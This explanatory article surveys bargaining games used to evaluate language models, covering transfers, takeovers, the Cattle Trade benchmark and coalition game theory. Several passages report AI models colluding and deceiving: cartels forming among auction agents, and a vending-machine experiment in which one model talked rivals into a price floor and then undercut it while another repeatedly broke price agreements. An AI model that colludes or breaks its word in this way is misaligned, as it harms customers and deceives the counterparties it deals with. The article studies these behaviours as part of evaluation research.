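# Bargaining games with transfers and takeovers for language models: how they measure cooperation, coalitions and exploitation

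## What are bargaining games with transfers and takeovers?

A bargaining game is a contest with fixed rules in which each participant's result depends on the deals it makes with the others. Some of these games allow transfers, which are payments from one participant to another, and takeovers, in which one participant acquires what another owns. Economists have run bargaining games with human subjects since the mid-twentieth century. In the 2020s, researchers began running them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether the models cooperate, whom they side with and whom they exploit.

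Suppose three players, North, East and South, start with 45, 50 and 30 coins. A player with at least twice as many coins as another may take all of the other's coins, but nobody has enough to do so at the start. East writes privately to South and proposes an alliance against North, in which South pays East five coins now and neither moves against the other for the rest of the game. South pays, leaving East with 55 coins and South with 25. East now has more than twice as many coins as South and takes them all on the next turn. The game ends with East holding 80 coins, North 45 and South none.

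Each *player* in such a game is one language model in one seat, with its instructions and its record of play so far, so a model that fills two seats counts as two players. A *payoff* is a player's final result under the rules. A *transfer* (economists also say "side payment") is a payment of money or other assets from one player to another, such as South's five coins. A *coalition* is two or more players who coordinate their moves, whether or not the rules enforce their agreement, as East and South did for one turn. A *takeover*, such as East's last move, is a move by which a player or coalition acquires another player's assets, with or without the owner's consent. East's gain at the end was *exploitation* because it came at South's expense and through South's misplaced trust.

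South lacked a *binding agreement*, meaning a deal that the game's rules enforce. If the pact had been binding, the game's software would have blocked East's last move, and South would have stayed in play with 25 coins, out of North's reach as well. Designers have to decide which statements are binding. In the two-party bargaining environment of Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), models make binding offers through tool calls, which are structured commands that the software executes, and send ordinary messages separately, so a program can score the offers without interpreting the messages.

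### Three kinds of takeover

A takeover can be a sale that the owner accepts, a forced purchase at a price, or a seizure by whoever has more resources or votes. If assets worth *v* to their owner and *w* to the acquirer change hands at price *p*, the owner's position changes by *p* − *v* and the acquirer's by *w* − *p*. These changes add up to *w* − *v* whatever the price, so a takeover creates value only if the assets are worth more to the acquirer than to the owner. The price determines how that value is divided. In the scene above, a coin was worth the same to everybody, and the three players held 125 coins in total at both the beginning and the end.

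In an accepted sale, the owner can refuse, and presumably will unless it thinks *p* is at least *v*. An owner who loses by selling has misjudged the assets or believed something false. In a forced purchase, the owner is paid but cannot refuse, and it loses whenever *p* is below *v*. The owner's outcome then depends heavily on whether the rules fix the price or the players bid for it. In a seizure, *p* is zero, so the owner loses all of *v*, and its only protection is to be too strong to attack or to have allies.

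Published games for language models seldom include transfers or takeovers. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early one with both trade and seizure. Nine agents start with two units of food and ten of land each, and every day they choose whether to farm, trade or rob one another. A randomly drawn strength score affects who wins a robbery. The agents robbed freely at first and later submitted to a single ruler in return for protection. This simulation of a society was meant to test Thomas Hobbes's theory of the social contract rather than to compare models. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) combines auctions with "trade challenges", in which players make hidden offers, over 50 to 60 turns. A challenge is in effect a forced purchase if the challenged player cannot decline. The Buyout Game, a multiplayer benchmark for language models, has both transfers and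 takeovers.

### Keeping one's earnings, or winning

Whether a move is sensible can depend on the scoring rule. In many games, players keep what they earn. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes one such game, in which people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents trade coloured chips. Each player has its own private values for the colours and tries to maximise its own gain, and another player's profit does not reduce its score. If North, in the invented scene, plays by such a rule, its 45 coins are a decent result and it has little reason to care what East does to South.

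Under a *winner-take-all* rule, only the last or richest player gets a reward. North's 45 coins are then worth no more than South's zero, so North should have outbid East for South's support. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) uses this rule for a game in which seven players talk in private and vote. The rule makes every gain by a rival a threat. Players who can no longer win have nothing left to play for except deciding who does, which board-game players call *kingmaking*. A model that betrays its allies under this rule may simply be following the instructions, but the same betrayal is harder to excuse in a game where the model could have kept its earnings and left the ally alone.

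Coalitions need at least three players. Among *n* players there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. Two players can form only one group, which leaves nobody outside it to work against. They can still fail to agree or cheat each other, but neither can threaten to deal with someone else. Three players can form four groups, three of which leave somebody out, so each player can look for a better partner, and the one left out can try to get back in by offering better terms. Murphy's seven players can form 120 groups.

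### What a game records that a questionnaire does not

A bargaining game can test whether a model keeps a promise to a weaker ally when breaking it would pay 25 coins. If we only asked the model, its answer would have no consequences for it. In a game the model has to act, and the *harness*, the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its messages and carries out its moves, logs every transfer with its size and date. The harness also logs the target of each takeover. If a player could have taken over either of two rivals and chose the poorer one, or the one that had trusted it, that choice reveals something that its opinions about fairness would not. The log includes messages alongside moves, so a reader can compare what a player promised with what it did.

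In 1942, the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman criticized an experiment based on imaginary purchases of hats and coats. They wrote that answers to hypothetical questions were worthless because "the subject cannot know how he would react". Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, traces the practice of paying subjects according to how they play back to this criticism. Games for language models only partly answer this objection. The model's moves have real consequences inside the game, but nobody pays the model, and its goal of collecting coins comes from a sentence in its instructions.

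A program can add up the coins in a game's log, but deciding whether "I have no plans to attack you" was a promise takes judgement, and researchers often leave that to another model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark drawn from business-school negotiation exercises, reports a judge's assessments of deception and reputation alongside the outcomes of the deals. Those assessments could change with a different judge, while a count of transfers would not.

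### From paid subjects to language models

In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the Rand Corporation, had two people play the game later known as the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times for pennies. In equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, the first subject would have earned nothing and the second $0.50. If they had cooperated throughout, they would have earned $0.50 and $1.00. Roth recounts that they actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, much more than the theory predicted but well short of what full cooperation would have given them. John Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can punish and reward the other. The same objection applies to language models that carry a record of earlier rounds. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood concluded that bargainers tend to split the difference,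 and he proposed setting the payment this way in ordinary deals such as the sale of a used car.

Nash, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering soon tried games with more than two players. They hid the opponents' identities from each subject, allowed only a few kinds of bid, and paid everyone in proportion to results. Their 1954 report ended with advice that is still relevant to designing these games. Experimenters should not keep the same group together, and they should prefer games that put players in unequal positions, because players in equal positions tended to agree on equal shares and stop competing. (Nash also helped invent So Long Sucker, a parlour game of alliances and betrayal that researchers have since had language models play.) In 1960, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker had pairs of anonymous subjects bargain over a price and a quantity. The more the subjects knew about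 each other's payoffs, the more often they agreed on the quantity that maximized their combined payoff, and the more often they chose a price that paid both the same.

The first negotiation tests for large language models were simpler than this. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two models haggle over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10, and the final price measured their skill. After each round, a third model gave one of the players three suggestions for the next. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 kept improving over several rounds. A player that pushed for a better price was more likely to end with no deal.

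*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform with three two-player games. In the first, each player has plenty of one resource and little of another, and they trade. The second is a version of the ultimatum game that allows counteroffers. One player proposes how to split $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the third, a seller who values an object at 40 negotiates with a buyer who values it at 60. Any sale creates a *surplus* of 20, which is the total value the parties gain compared with having no deal, and the price determines how they divide it. GPT-4 as buyer paid 41 on average, so it kept 19 of the 20. *Efficiency* is the surplus the players realised divided by the largest surplus possible, so in this game it is 100 per cent if they agree on any price and zero if they don't agree.

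In the swapping game, the scoring rule also affects which model ranks higher. Bianchi and colleagues recorded both average payoffs and wins, with a win going to the player who ended a trade with more than the other. Moving second against Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76 per cent of the games that had a winner, with an average payoff of 1.38. Claude 2.1 won 72 per cent when it moved second against GPT-4, but its average payoff was higher, at 2.45.

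In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models negotiate deals such as a rental agreement. Each model had a private table of what every possible term was worth to it, and if the two failed to agree on any issue, both scored zero. Before each public message, a model wrote a private note listing the terms it would accept. If it then made an offer outside that list, Davidson and colleagues marked it as unfaithful to its own reasoning. GPT-4 did best on this measure and followed instructions perfectly, but two copies of it agreed in only 28 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent for two copies of Claude 2. The models struggled most with games that had room for mutual gain. Davidson and colleagues also argued that games are better tests than fixed question sets, because questions leak into training data and become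 too easy as models improve, whereas an opponent in a game improves too.

The models in these studies are long out of date, and their rankings are only of historical interest. The designs matter more, because they left out most of what happened to South. Every game had two players, money changed hands only as part of the deal under discussion, and no player could take over another. *GLEE* (2024), a later attempt to standardise the field, offers many variations and good measures of gain, efficiency and fairness, but it is also limited to two players.

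Games with more players existed by then, but few measured how players might act together against others. A survey of 32 evaluations of interacting AI agents sorted them by the kind of failure they measured. Twenty-six dealt with miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together. About half dealt with conflict between agents whose goals differ. Only five dealt with collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, and all five used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, whose rules call for deception. Such games can show that a model is able to collude, but they are weak evidence that it would do so unprompted.

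The counts are rough because the search took the first 500 results from Google Scholar and one person sorted them. The search also missed work on markets. Sara Fish and Yannai Gonczarowski had already studied collusion among language models that set prices over many rounds. The grant proposal *Evaluating the Tacit Coordination Capacity and Decision Theory of LMs* cites their work as settled evidence that models can collude. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions among three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Cartels formed even though the prompts, which explained how to send messages, allowed players to stay silent.

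## How is such a game set up for language models?

The Buyout Game, which appeared in May 2026, comes closest to the scene with North, East and South. Eight language models start with unequal balances. They can pay one another in private, they vote in public, and the game has a winner-take-all buyout phase. Only an outline of the rules is available, and it leaves out what a buyout costs and what happens to the target. Without those details, we can't tell whether a buyout is a sale, a forced purchase or a seizure, or which players have reason to fear one. A large fixed price would limit buyouts to rich players, while a price that rose with the target's balance would make the poorest players the cheapest to buy. Whatever the buyout rules are, it matters that payments are private and votes are public, because a player could pay for a vote and the others would see only the vote.

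Cattle Trade has no votes or messages, but its rules and prompts are available in full, so we can follow it move by move.

### The rules of Cattle Trade

Müller and Müller adapted the game from Kuhhandel (*You're Bluffing!* in English), a card game by Rüdiger Koltze that Ravensburger published in 1985. In the standard set-up, four players collect animal cards. The deck has four cards for each of ten animals, and only a complete set of four, called a quartet, scores. A chicken quartet is worth 10 and a horse quartet 1,000, with the other eight animals in between. Each player starts with money cards worth 90 coins in total: four 10s, one 50 and two zeros. Coins left over at the end don't count towards the score.

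On its turn, a player either auctions a card from the deck or challenges an opponent for an animal. In an auction, the other three players bid simultaneously in rounds until all of them pass in the same round. The auctioneer then either sells the card to the highest bidder for the amount bid or uses the "buy-right", which means paying the highest bidder that amount and keeping the card. If the highest bid for a sheep is 60, for example, the bidder either buys the sheep for 60 coins or receives 60 coins from the auctioneer. A low bid lets the auctioneer keep the card cheaply, while a high bid gives the auctioneer more money if it sells. If nobody bids in the first two rounds, the auctioneer gets the card for free.

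Players may bid more than they have. If such a bid wins, the bidder must show everyone its money and the auction restarts. A second overbid disqualifies the bidder from that auction.

Players don't give change, so a player who owes 60 coins and has only a 100 card pays 100, and the other player keeps the extra 40. In auctions, the harness selects the combination of cards that overpays least, but a player whose only card is a 500 must still pay all of it, even for a low-value animal such as a chicken.

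Players receive most of their money during the game. Whenever a donkey comes up for auction, the bank gives every player a card worth 50 coins for the first donkey, then 100, 200 and 500. Four players start with 360 coins between them and the donkeys add 3,400, so about nine-tenths of all the money comes from donkeys, and more than half comes from the last one. The shuffle determines when the donkeys appear, so a player that spends its first 90 coins on geese may have nothing left when a horse comes up.

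The final score multiplies the total value of a player's quartets by their number. For *n* quartets with values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ,

score = *n* × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ).

Cows and horses score 2 × (800 + 1,000) = 3,600. Sheep, goats and pigs score 3 × (250 + 350 + 650) = 3,750, although each is worth less than a cow quartet. If a player's *n* quartets have a total value of *V*, one more quartet of value *v* adds *V* + (*n* + 1)*v* to the player's score. A quartet of chickens, with a value of 10, therefore adds 1,830 points for a player with cows and horses, but only 10 for a player with no quartets.

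Because of this rule, a takeover in Cattle Trade can create value, unlike East's seizure of South's coins. The last chicken may be useless to its owner but worth 1,830 points to the leader. The owner cannot share in those points. It can only ask for coins, which help it only if there are still animals to buy.

### A trade challenge with numbers

A player can challenge any opponent who owns the same kind of animal. The challenger offers money cards face down, so the opponent sees how many there are but not what they are worth. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or counter with its own face-down offer. If it counters, the two swap offers, and whoever offered more takes the animal from the other. The loser gives up two animal cards if both players hold a pair, and one otherwise.

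Suppose North has three horses and East has the fourth. North holds cards worth 170 coins (100, 50, 10, 10, 0, 0), and East has its opening 90. North offers 60 by putting down a 50, a 10 and a zero. East can see that the offer is three cards, but not what they are worth.

| East's reply | North's coins afterwards | East's coins afterwards | Horses (North, East) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 110 | 150 | 4, 0 |
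| Counters with 70 | 180 | 80 | 2, 2 |
| Counters with 50 | 160 | 100 | 4, 0 |

After a counter, the winner pays only the difference between the two offers, because it receives the loser's money. By countering with 70, East buys a horse for a net 10 coins and breaks up North's set. Countering with 50 is a mistake, because East loses the horse anyway and ends up with 50 coins fewer than if it had accepted. Countering makes sense only for a player that expects to beat the hidden amount.

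North could also have bluffed by putting down its two zeros. If East accepts, North completes its quartet for free. But a bluff also puts the challenger's own animals at risk, because if East counters with a single 10, East takes one of North's horses for 10 coins.

East cannot refuse the challenge, so it is a forced purchase, except that the owner can become the buyer by offering more. This defence requires money. Equal offers lead to a new round of offers, and the challenger wins after three ties. A player without coins can at best tie with a bluff offer of zero, so it will lose its animal for nothing, when 10 coins could have won.

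Müller and Müller describe two details of the challenge inconsistently. When both players hold a pair, two cards change hands in the main account of the rules, but all cards of that kind change hands in the prompt. The result is the same, because there are four cards of each kind and two players with at least two each must have exactly two each. The second difference could matter more. In the main account, both offers are revealed after a counter. In the prompt, each of the two players counts their new money in secret, and the rest of the table learns only who won. The sample log in the prompt follows this second version. If bystanders saw the amounts, they would know much more about whom they could afford to challenge next.

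### What a model sees and what it sends back

Before each decision, the harness sends the model a written description of the game. It lists the model's own money and animals, every opponent's animals, the number of money cards each opponent has, the number of cards left in the deck and the possible challenges. Opponents appear as "Player 1" or "Player 2", without their model names. The model replies with a short explanation and a move in a fixed format that a program can read. To make a challenge, it names the opponent, the animal and each money card it puts down, so the model chooses whether to bluff.

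Every model got the same instructions, which gave the rules and a brief statement of its aim but no advice on strategy. The model was to try to win and to maximise its expected score, and these two goals can conflict. Near the end, a player in third place may have to choose between a safe small quartet and a gamble on a large one that lowers its expected score but gives it some chance of first place. Müller and Müller count only the highest score in a game as a win, and they rate models by how often they finish ahead of others, so their ranking favours the gamble.

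The description shows the model only roughly the last ten events of the game's history, along with the model's own notes, a scratchpad of about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). After the model's turn, the harness calls the same model again to rewrite the notes if anything new has happened. Later in the game, the model has a record of early events only if it kept them in its notes.

### The 242 games

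Müller and Müller tested seven language models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from Google; GPT-5.4 Nano from OpenAI; and DeepSeek v3.2. They chose these models for their low cost and ran them all at low reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Müller and Müller also wrote three programs that follow fixed strategies and do not learn. TrackerAgent records every card and payment it has observed, uses them to estimate how much money each opponent has, and bids just above what it estimates a rival can pay. SetRaceAgent bids high for animals that bring it close to a quartet and ignores animals whose quartet it can no longer complete. EconomyAgent limits its spending on each turn to a share of its wealth and tries not to enrich players who are already rich.

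Language models filled all four seats in 70 of the games, and in the other 172 one language model played against three of the programs. Four equally good players would each win a quarter of their games. Against the programs, Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9 per cent of its 28 games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50 per cent. The next best of the models that played 28 games, GPT-5.4 Nano, won 14.3 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only four of these games and won one. EconomyAgent was the easiest program to beat. Tables with two TrackerAgents were the hardest, and only Gemini 3 Flash won more than half its games there.

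Müller and Müller based the overall ranking on the 70 games among language models and 28 of the mixed games. The rating in the table is TrueSkill, which estimates skill from the order in which players finish. The efficiency column gives the median number of points a player scored per coin spent.

| Player | Rating | Points per coin spent | Challenges it accepted | Own offers worth zero | Auctions with an overbid |
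|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 36.3% | 8.8% | 0.00% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 32.1% | 7.0% | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 | 1.46 | 34.8% | 23.0% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 44.3% | 15.7% | 0.43% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 45.1% | 17.0% | 0.49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 28.6% | 15.2% | 0.47% |
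| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 | 0.78 | 14.8% | 30.6% | 0.00% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 26.4% | 15.6% | 0.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 51.1% | 25.7% | 1.20% |

TrackerAgent finished above six of the seven language models and SetRaceAgent above five. The gaps near the top are small compared with the uncertainty of about three points either way, so the order of the first four could easily change with more games. Luck also affects scores heavily. Gemini 3 Flash's score for a single game ranged from zero to over 10,000 points, and Müller and Müller suspect that the order of the deck matters more than where a player sits.

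Müller and Müller presented an earlier version at a workshop, with six language models and 33 games. They described those models as "frontier" and the seven in the later version as "cost-efficient". The later results are the ones to use because they come from about seven times as many games.

### What predicted success

Müller and Müller conclude that the best players spent efficiently, avoided wasteful mistakes and bid differently early and late in the game. In the table, the four top players all scored at least 1.46 points per coin, and no other player scored more than 0.80. But points also decide the winner, so a winning player will tend to look efficient whether or not efficiency made it win. The number of coins spent per completed quartet is slightly better evidence. Top players spent 600 to 750, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent 1,193. However, this measure also improves when a player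 happens to complete its sets.

The evidence from bid timing is less circular. Müller and Müller divided each bid by the value of the animal's quartet. Gemini 3 Flash's bids rose from an average of 0.26 early in the game to 2.49 late, and TrackerAgent's rose from 0.06 to 1.92. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's barely changed, from 2.07 to 2.08. Waiting makes sense in this game because most of the money comes later and a card is worth more to a player who already has the other three. But DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano also bid high by the end and did badly. The measure also depends on which animals come up, since a bid of 50 counts as 5 for a chicken and 0.05 for a horse.

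Overbidding was rare. The programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did it, and the player that overbid most often did so in only 1.2 per cent of auctions, too few to explain a last-place finish. Overbidding is more plausibly a sign that a model was failing to keep track of its money. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged an opponent for a goose when it had no money cards, and lost to a counteroffer of 10 coins.

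The two best language models bluffed least and the worst bluffed most. But TrackerAgent bluffed more often than any of the language models and came second overall. It adjusts its offers to its estimate of the target's cash, so its bluffs may have been better suited to each opponent. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have done something similar. In the games that Müller and Müller examined closely, it offered nothing to opponents who had run out of money and more than 500 coins to rich ones when the animal was valuable. It also once paid far more than a quartet's face value to complete its fourth quartet and gained about 1,800 points, as expected from the scoring rule.

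Some models often raise their own bids when they are already the highest bidder. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds of one auction in which nobody else was bidding. Three of the weaker models made about three-quarters of their bids when already in the lead. SetRaceAgent did so 67 per cent of the time and finished fourth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely did it and finished ninth. Müller and Müller therefore treat the rate as a tendency to keep raising rather than a count of mistakes.

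Long reasoning wasn't necessary to play well. The two best language models were Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote about 1,500 tokens for each decision, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which wrote about 80.

The programs' success does not prove that language models cannot do simple bookkeeping, because TrackerAgent keeps a perfect record of the whole game, while the models had only ten recent events and a short page of notes. Müller and Müller argue that the models and TrackerAgent received the same observable information, but this is true only at any one moment. A fairer test would give a model the complete log or limit TrackerAgent's memory. They also argue that the models' errors must come from poor reasoning and not from their instructions, because the programs avoid overbidding without any prompt. This argument is weak, since a programmer who makes a program check its money before bidding has given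 it an instruction, and the models got no such advice.

Müller and Müller also suggest that cheap models have the separate skills but fail to combine them. The games can't show this, because nobody tested the same models on auctions alone or on hidden offers alone. The models' ranking in the games does differ from their ranking on a general test of ability, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last of the models compared, well behind GPT-5.4 Nano. But the index tested GPT-5.4 Nano at its highest reasoning setting and Cattle Trade used a low one, which may explain part of the disagreement.

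### What designers can change

Cattle Trade's software can shrink the game to two players and three kinds of animal, which takes about 20 turns and 50 model calls, or enlarge it to five players with sets of five. These settings mostly affect cost and length, while other choices affect what the game measures.

Players in Cattle Trade cannot talk to each other, so two models could cooperate only through their moves, for example by never challenging each other. The log would look much the same if they had avoided each other by chance. Müller and Müller mention chat as a possible addition because it would let players signal alliances and persuade one another. Ecosyste.ms' *Elimination Game Benchmark* describes a game in which players talk both publicly and privately, form alliances and vote one another out. A player can promise the same thing to two rivals in private messages, whereas everyone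 sees a public promise, including the player it is meant to leave out.

Letting models talk doesn't guarantee that their messages will affect the outcome. Abdelnabi and colleagues based a 2024 benchmark on Scoreable Games, a format for teaching negotiation through rounds of group discussion, which *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) traces back to 1985. Garcia and colleagues repeated the work in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* and found that a single model working alone did about as well in many scenarios as a group of models negotiating. To study persuasion, a designer should therefore also run the same game without messages and see whether the results change.

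A designer also has to decide which promises are binding. In Softmax's *negotiation games*, as in the bargaining environment of Bergemann and colleagues, only the offers bind. Two players divide a pool of items, and each offer can carry a short message, but only the resulting deal counts towards the score. A player can mislead its opponent about what it wants, but it can't go back on a deal. The game therefore measures bargaining and gives little evidence of whether a player would keep its word.

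Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, does not enforce agreements. *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, from Dagens, describes second-hand one experiment in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same simulated street for a year. They could email one another and a "management" address, but management never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks below $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Over the whole run, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. The rivals repeatedly asked management for fines or a disqualification.

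Those counts need care. A model that makes many agreements has more opportunities to break one, so we would want to know how many each model made and kept. And these were agreements to keep prices up. Breaking them was bad for the other sellers and possibly good for customers, which makes the broken promise a poor measure of harm. Still, there would have been nothing to count if the software had held every seller to the agreed price. (Enforcement also changes which coalitions can last, which is a question for game theory.)

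Starting balances are easier to control. Every player in Cattle Trade begins with 90 coins, and every player in Outsmart, a minimal game for language models, begins with 12. Equal balances make it simpler to compare models, because a bad result can't be due to a smaller starting balance. They also make it harder to see how a strong player treats a weak one, since players become weak only through their own play or bad luck. In the Buyout Game, balances are unequal, so some players are weak from the first move. In theory, this also changes who can make a credible threat. To compare models in such a game, a designer would have to give each model the rich and poor starting positions equally often.

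Players can start with identical chips but different wealth. In the coloured-chip game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, three players each begin with ten chips of every colour in play. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody, but the value of a red chip is drawn separately for each player from between $0.10 and $1.00, so ten red chips may be worth $1 to one player and $10 to another. These differences give the players a reason to trade. They also mean that a player can finish richer than the others without making a good deal, so its gain over the starting value is a better measure of its bargaining than its final wealth.

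The chip game lasts nine turns and Softmax's at most ten. A fixed end can give one side a large advantage. In Softmax's game, the two players take turns to make an offer or accept the one on the table, and both get nothing if they run out of turns. Nobody can accept an offer made on the tenth turn, so if both players know the limit, the player who moves ninth can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its opponent then does better by accepting any positive amount than by refusing. In a game with unenforced promises, a known last turn also lets players betray an ally without fear of revenge. A designer can avoid this by ending the game at random. In Cattle Trade, players can only partly predict the end, because they can see how many cards remain in the deck but not how many more challenges there will be.

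A model also needs memory to take revenge. If its notes leave out that Player 2 cheated it on turn 12, it may trust Player 2 again on turn 30, and in the log this would look like forgiveness. Müller and Müller ran all their games with the scratchpad on, so they could not measure how much the notes helped. Between matches, Softmax hides the players behind aliases and draws new pairings, items and values, so nothing a player has learned about one opponent is useful against the next. This suits a test of bargaining skill, but not a study of whether models build up a reputation and protect it.

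Finally, the harness has to handle moves that the rules do not allow. In Cattle Trade, bids must be multiples of ten, so the harness changes a bid of 65 to 60. It raises a bid below the minimum to the minimum. If a model offers money cards that it doesn't have, the harness shows it the valid ones and prompts it again, then picks the cards itself if the model fails a second time. If a model challenges a player who doesn't own the animal, the harness substitutes the first valid opponent and animal on its list.

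The last of these repairs could mislead anyone who studies whom a model chooses to attack, because the software, not the model, would have picked the target in the log. A designer can avoid this by marking such moves and leaving them out of the analysis. Müller and Müller report that less than 1 per cent of each model's replies were unreadable or incomplete, but that figure doesn't include well-formed moves that break the rules.

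In the version of the auction used for the 242 games, the harness lets overbids stand and applies the penalty from the card game. In a faster version with a single round of sealed bids, it lowers them to the amount the player has, so Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would have had no overbids on its record. Garcia and colleagues found that small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had trouble keeping to the required format and giving coherent replies, so a low score for such a model may only mean that it couldn't follow the format.

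## What does game theory predict when players can pay and take over one another?

We can see from a game's log that East took South's coins, but not whether South played badly or was unlucky. To judge that, we need to know what a careful player would have done in South's place. That depends on whether the rules enforce agreements. If they do, the player has to work out how much each coalition can obtain and how its members will share it. Otherwise, the player also has to predict what their partners will do next.

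### The core and the Shapley value

Suppose that A holds 50 coins, B holds 30 and C holds 20. A coalition with more than half of the coins takes all 100, and its members can make a binding agreement on how to share them.

The *characteristic function*, *v*, gives the total *v*(*S*) that the members of each coalition *S* can get together. In this game, A with B, A with C, and all three together are each worth 100. Every other coalition is worth zero. A has exactly half of the coins, so a winning coalition must include A and at least one other player.

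A way of dividing the coins is in the *core* if no coalition could get more for its members by acting alone. If *N* is the set of all players and *x*(*S*) is the total share of the members of *S*, the core contains every division for which

*x*(*N*) = *v*(*N*), and *x*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S*.

A and B must therefore get at least 100 between them, which leaves nothing for C. The same holds for A and C, which leaves nothing for B, so the only division in the core gives A everything. If B asks for even one coin, A can turn to C, who would otherwise get nothing and should settle for less.

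The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each player its average contribution. Imagine the players joining a group one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player receives the amount by which its arrival raises the value of the group. For player *i* in a game with *n* players, this comes to

φᵢ = Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! (*n* − |*S*|)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

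where the sum runs over all coalitions *S* that contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of members. The first bracket is the probability that *i* arrives to complete exactly the group *S*. Three players can arrive in six orders. A's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one whenever A comes second or third, which happens in four of the six. B's arrival does so only when B comes straight after A, and the same goes for C. The Shapley values are therefore 66.7 for A and 16.7 each for B and C.

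Suppose that A pays B five coins as a gesture of goodwill before any coalition forms. The balances become 45, 35 and 20, and any two players now have a majority, including B and C. Whatever order the players join in, the second one always completes the winning group, so each player's Shapley value is 33.3. By giving B five of the 100 coins, A has halved its own value and doubled C's.

The payment also makes the core empty. For a split to be stable, each of the three pairs would need at least 100 coins, or 300 in total. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 200. Whichever pair forms, the third player can break it up. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C an even split, which is better for both of them, and the bidding can continue indefinitely.

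*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) measures this kind of instability by the least-core value, the smallest ε for which some division leaves no coalition able to gain more than ε by leaving. In the illustration, A's payment raises the least-core value from zero to 33.3. Across 10,000 random voting games for each setting, games with more unequal voting weights were less stable on average. In the illustration, though, the more unequal game is the stable one, because A's last five coins gave it a veto. So designers can't tell from the spread of starting balances alone whether coalitions will be stable.

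The core also depends on what happens to the losers. Suppose that A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 coins, and that players keep their coins when nobody assembles a majority. A alone is then worth 50, and so are B and C together, since neither side can take the other's coins. The Shapley values don't change, but the core is now empty. A and B together can take everything, as can A and C, so a division in the core would have to give C and B nothing. But B and C can keep 50 between them by staying together.

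The core also doesn't explain how players would reach a stable division, and language models start outside the core in nearly every game. *Attraction of the core and the cohesion flow* (2025) describes the usual interpretation, that players who agree on a core division will stick to it, and points out that researchers have paid less attention to what happens when play starts elsewhere.

### Why a weaker player should refuse

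If nobody enforces agreements, B has to consider what A could do after they take C's coins together. If A is stronger than B, it can then attack B, whatever it promised.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) developed a theory of this danger in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each player has a fixed amount of power. A coalition with more than half of the power in the current group can expel everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same to one another. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller coalition that has more than half of its power and is itself self-enforcing. A single player is always self-enforcing, because nobody is left to expel it. It follows that two players of unequal power are never self-enforcing, since the stronger one can expel the weaker.

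When A, B and C have powers of 50, 30 and 20 and can't make binding agreements, B and C should therefore each refuse to join A against the other. A can't expel both of them by itself, so all three stay. With binding agreements, the core would give A the whole 100.

The paper's own example begins with three players whose powers are 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so again all three stay. Then a fourth player with power 10 joins. The first three expel the newcomer, although it is the strongest player. Together they have 12 of the 22 units, and they know that none of them will be expelled afterwards. The newcomer can't save itself by recruiting two of them, because even with the players of power 4 and 5 it would have 10 of the 19 units and could then expel both.

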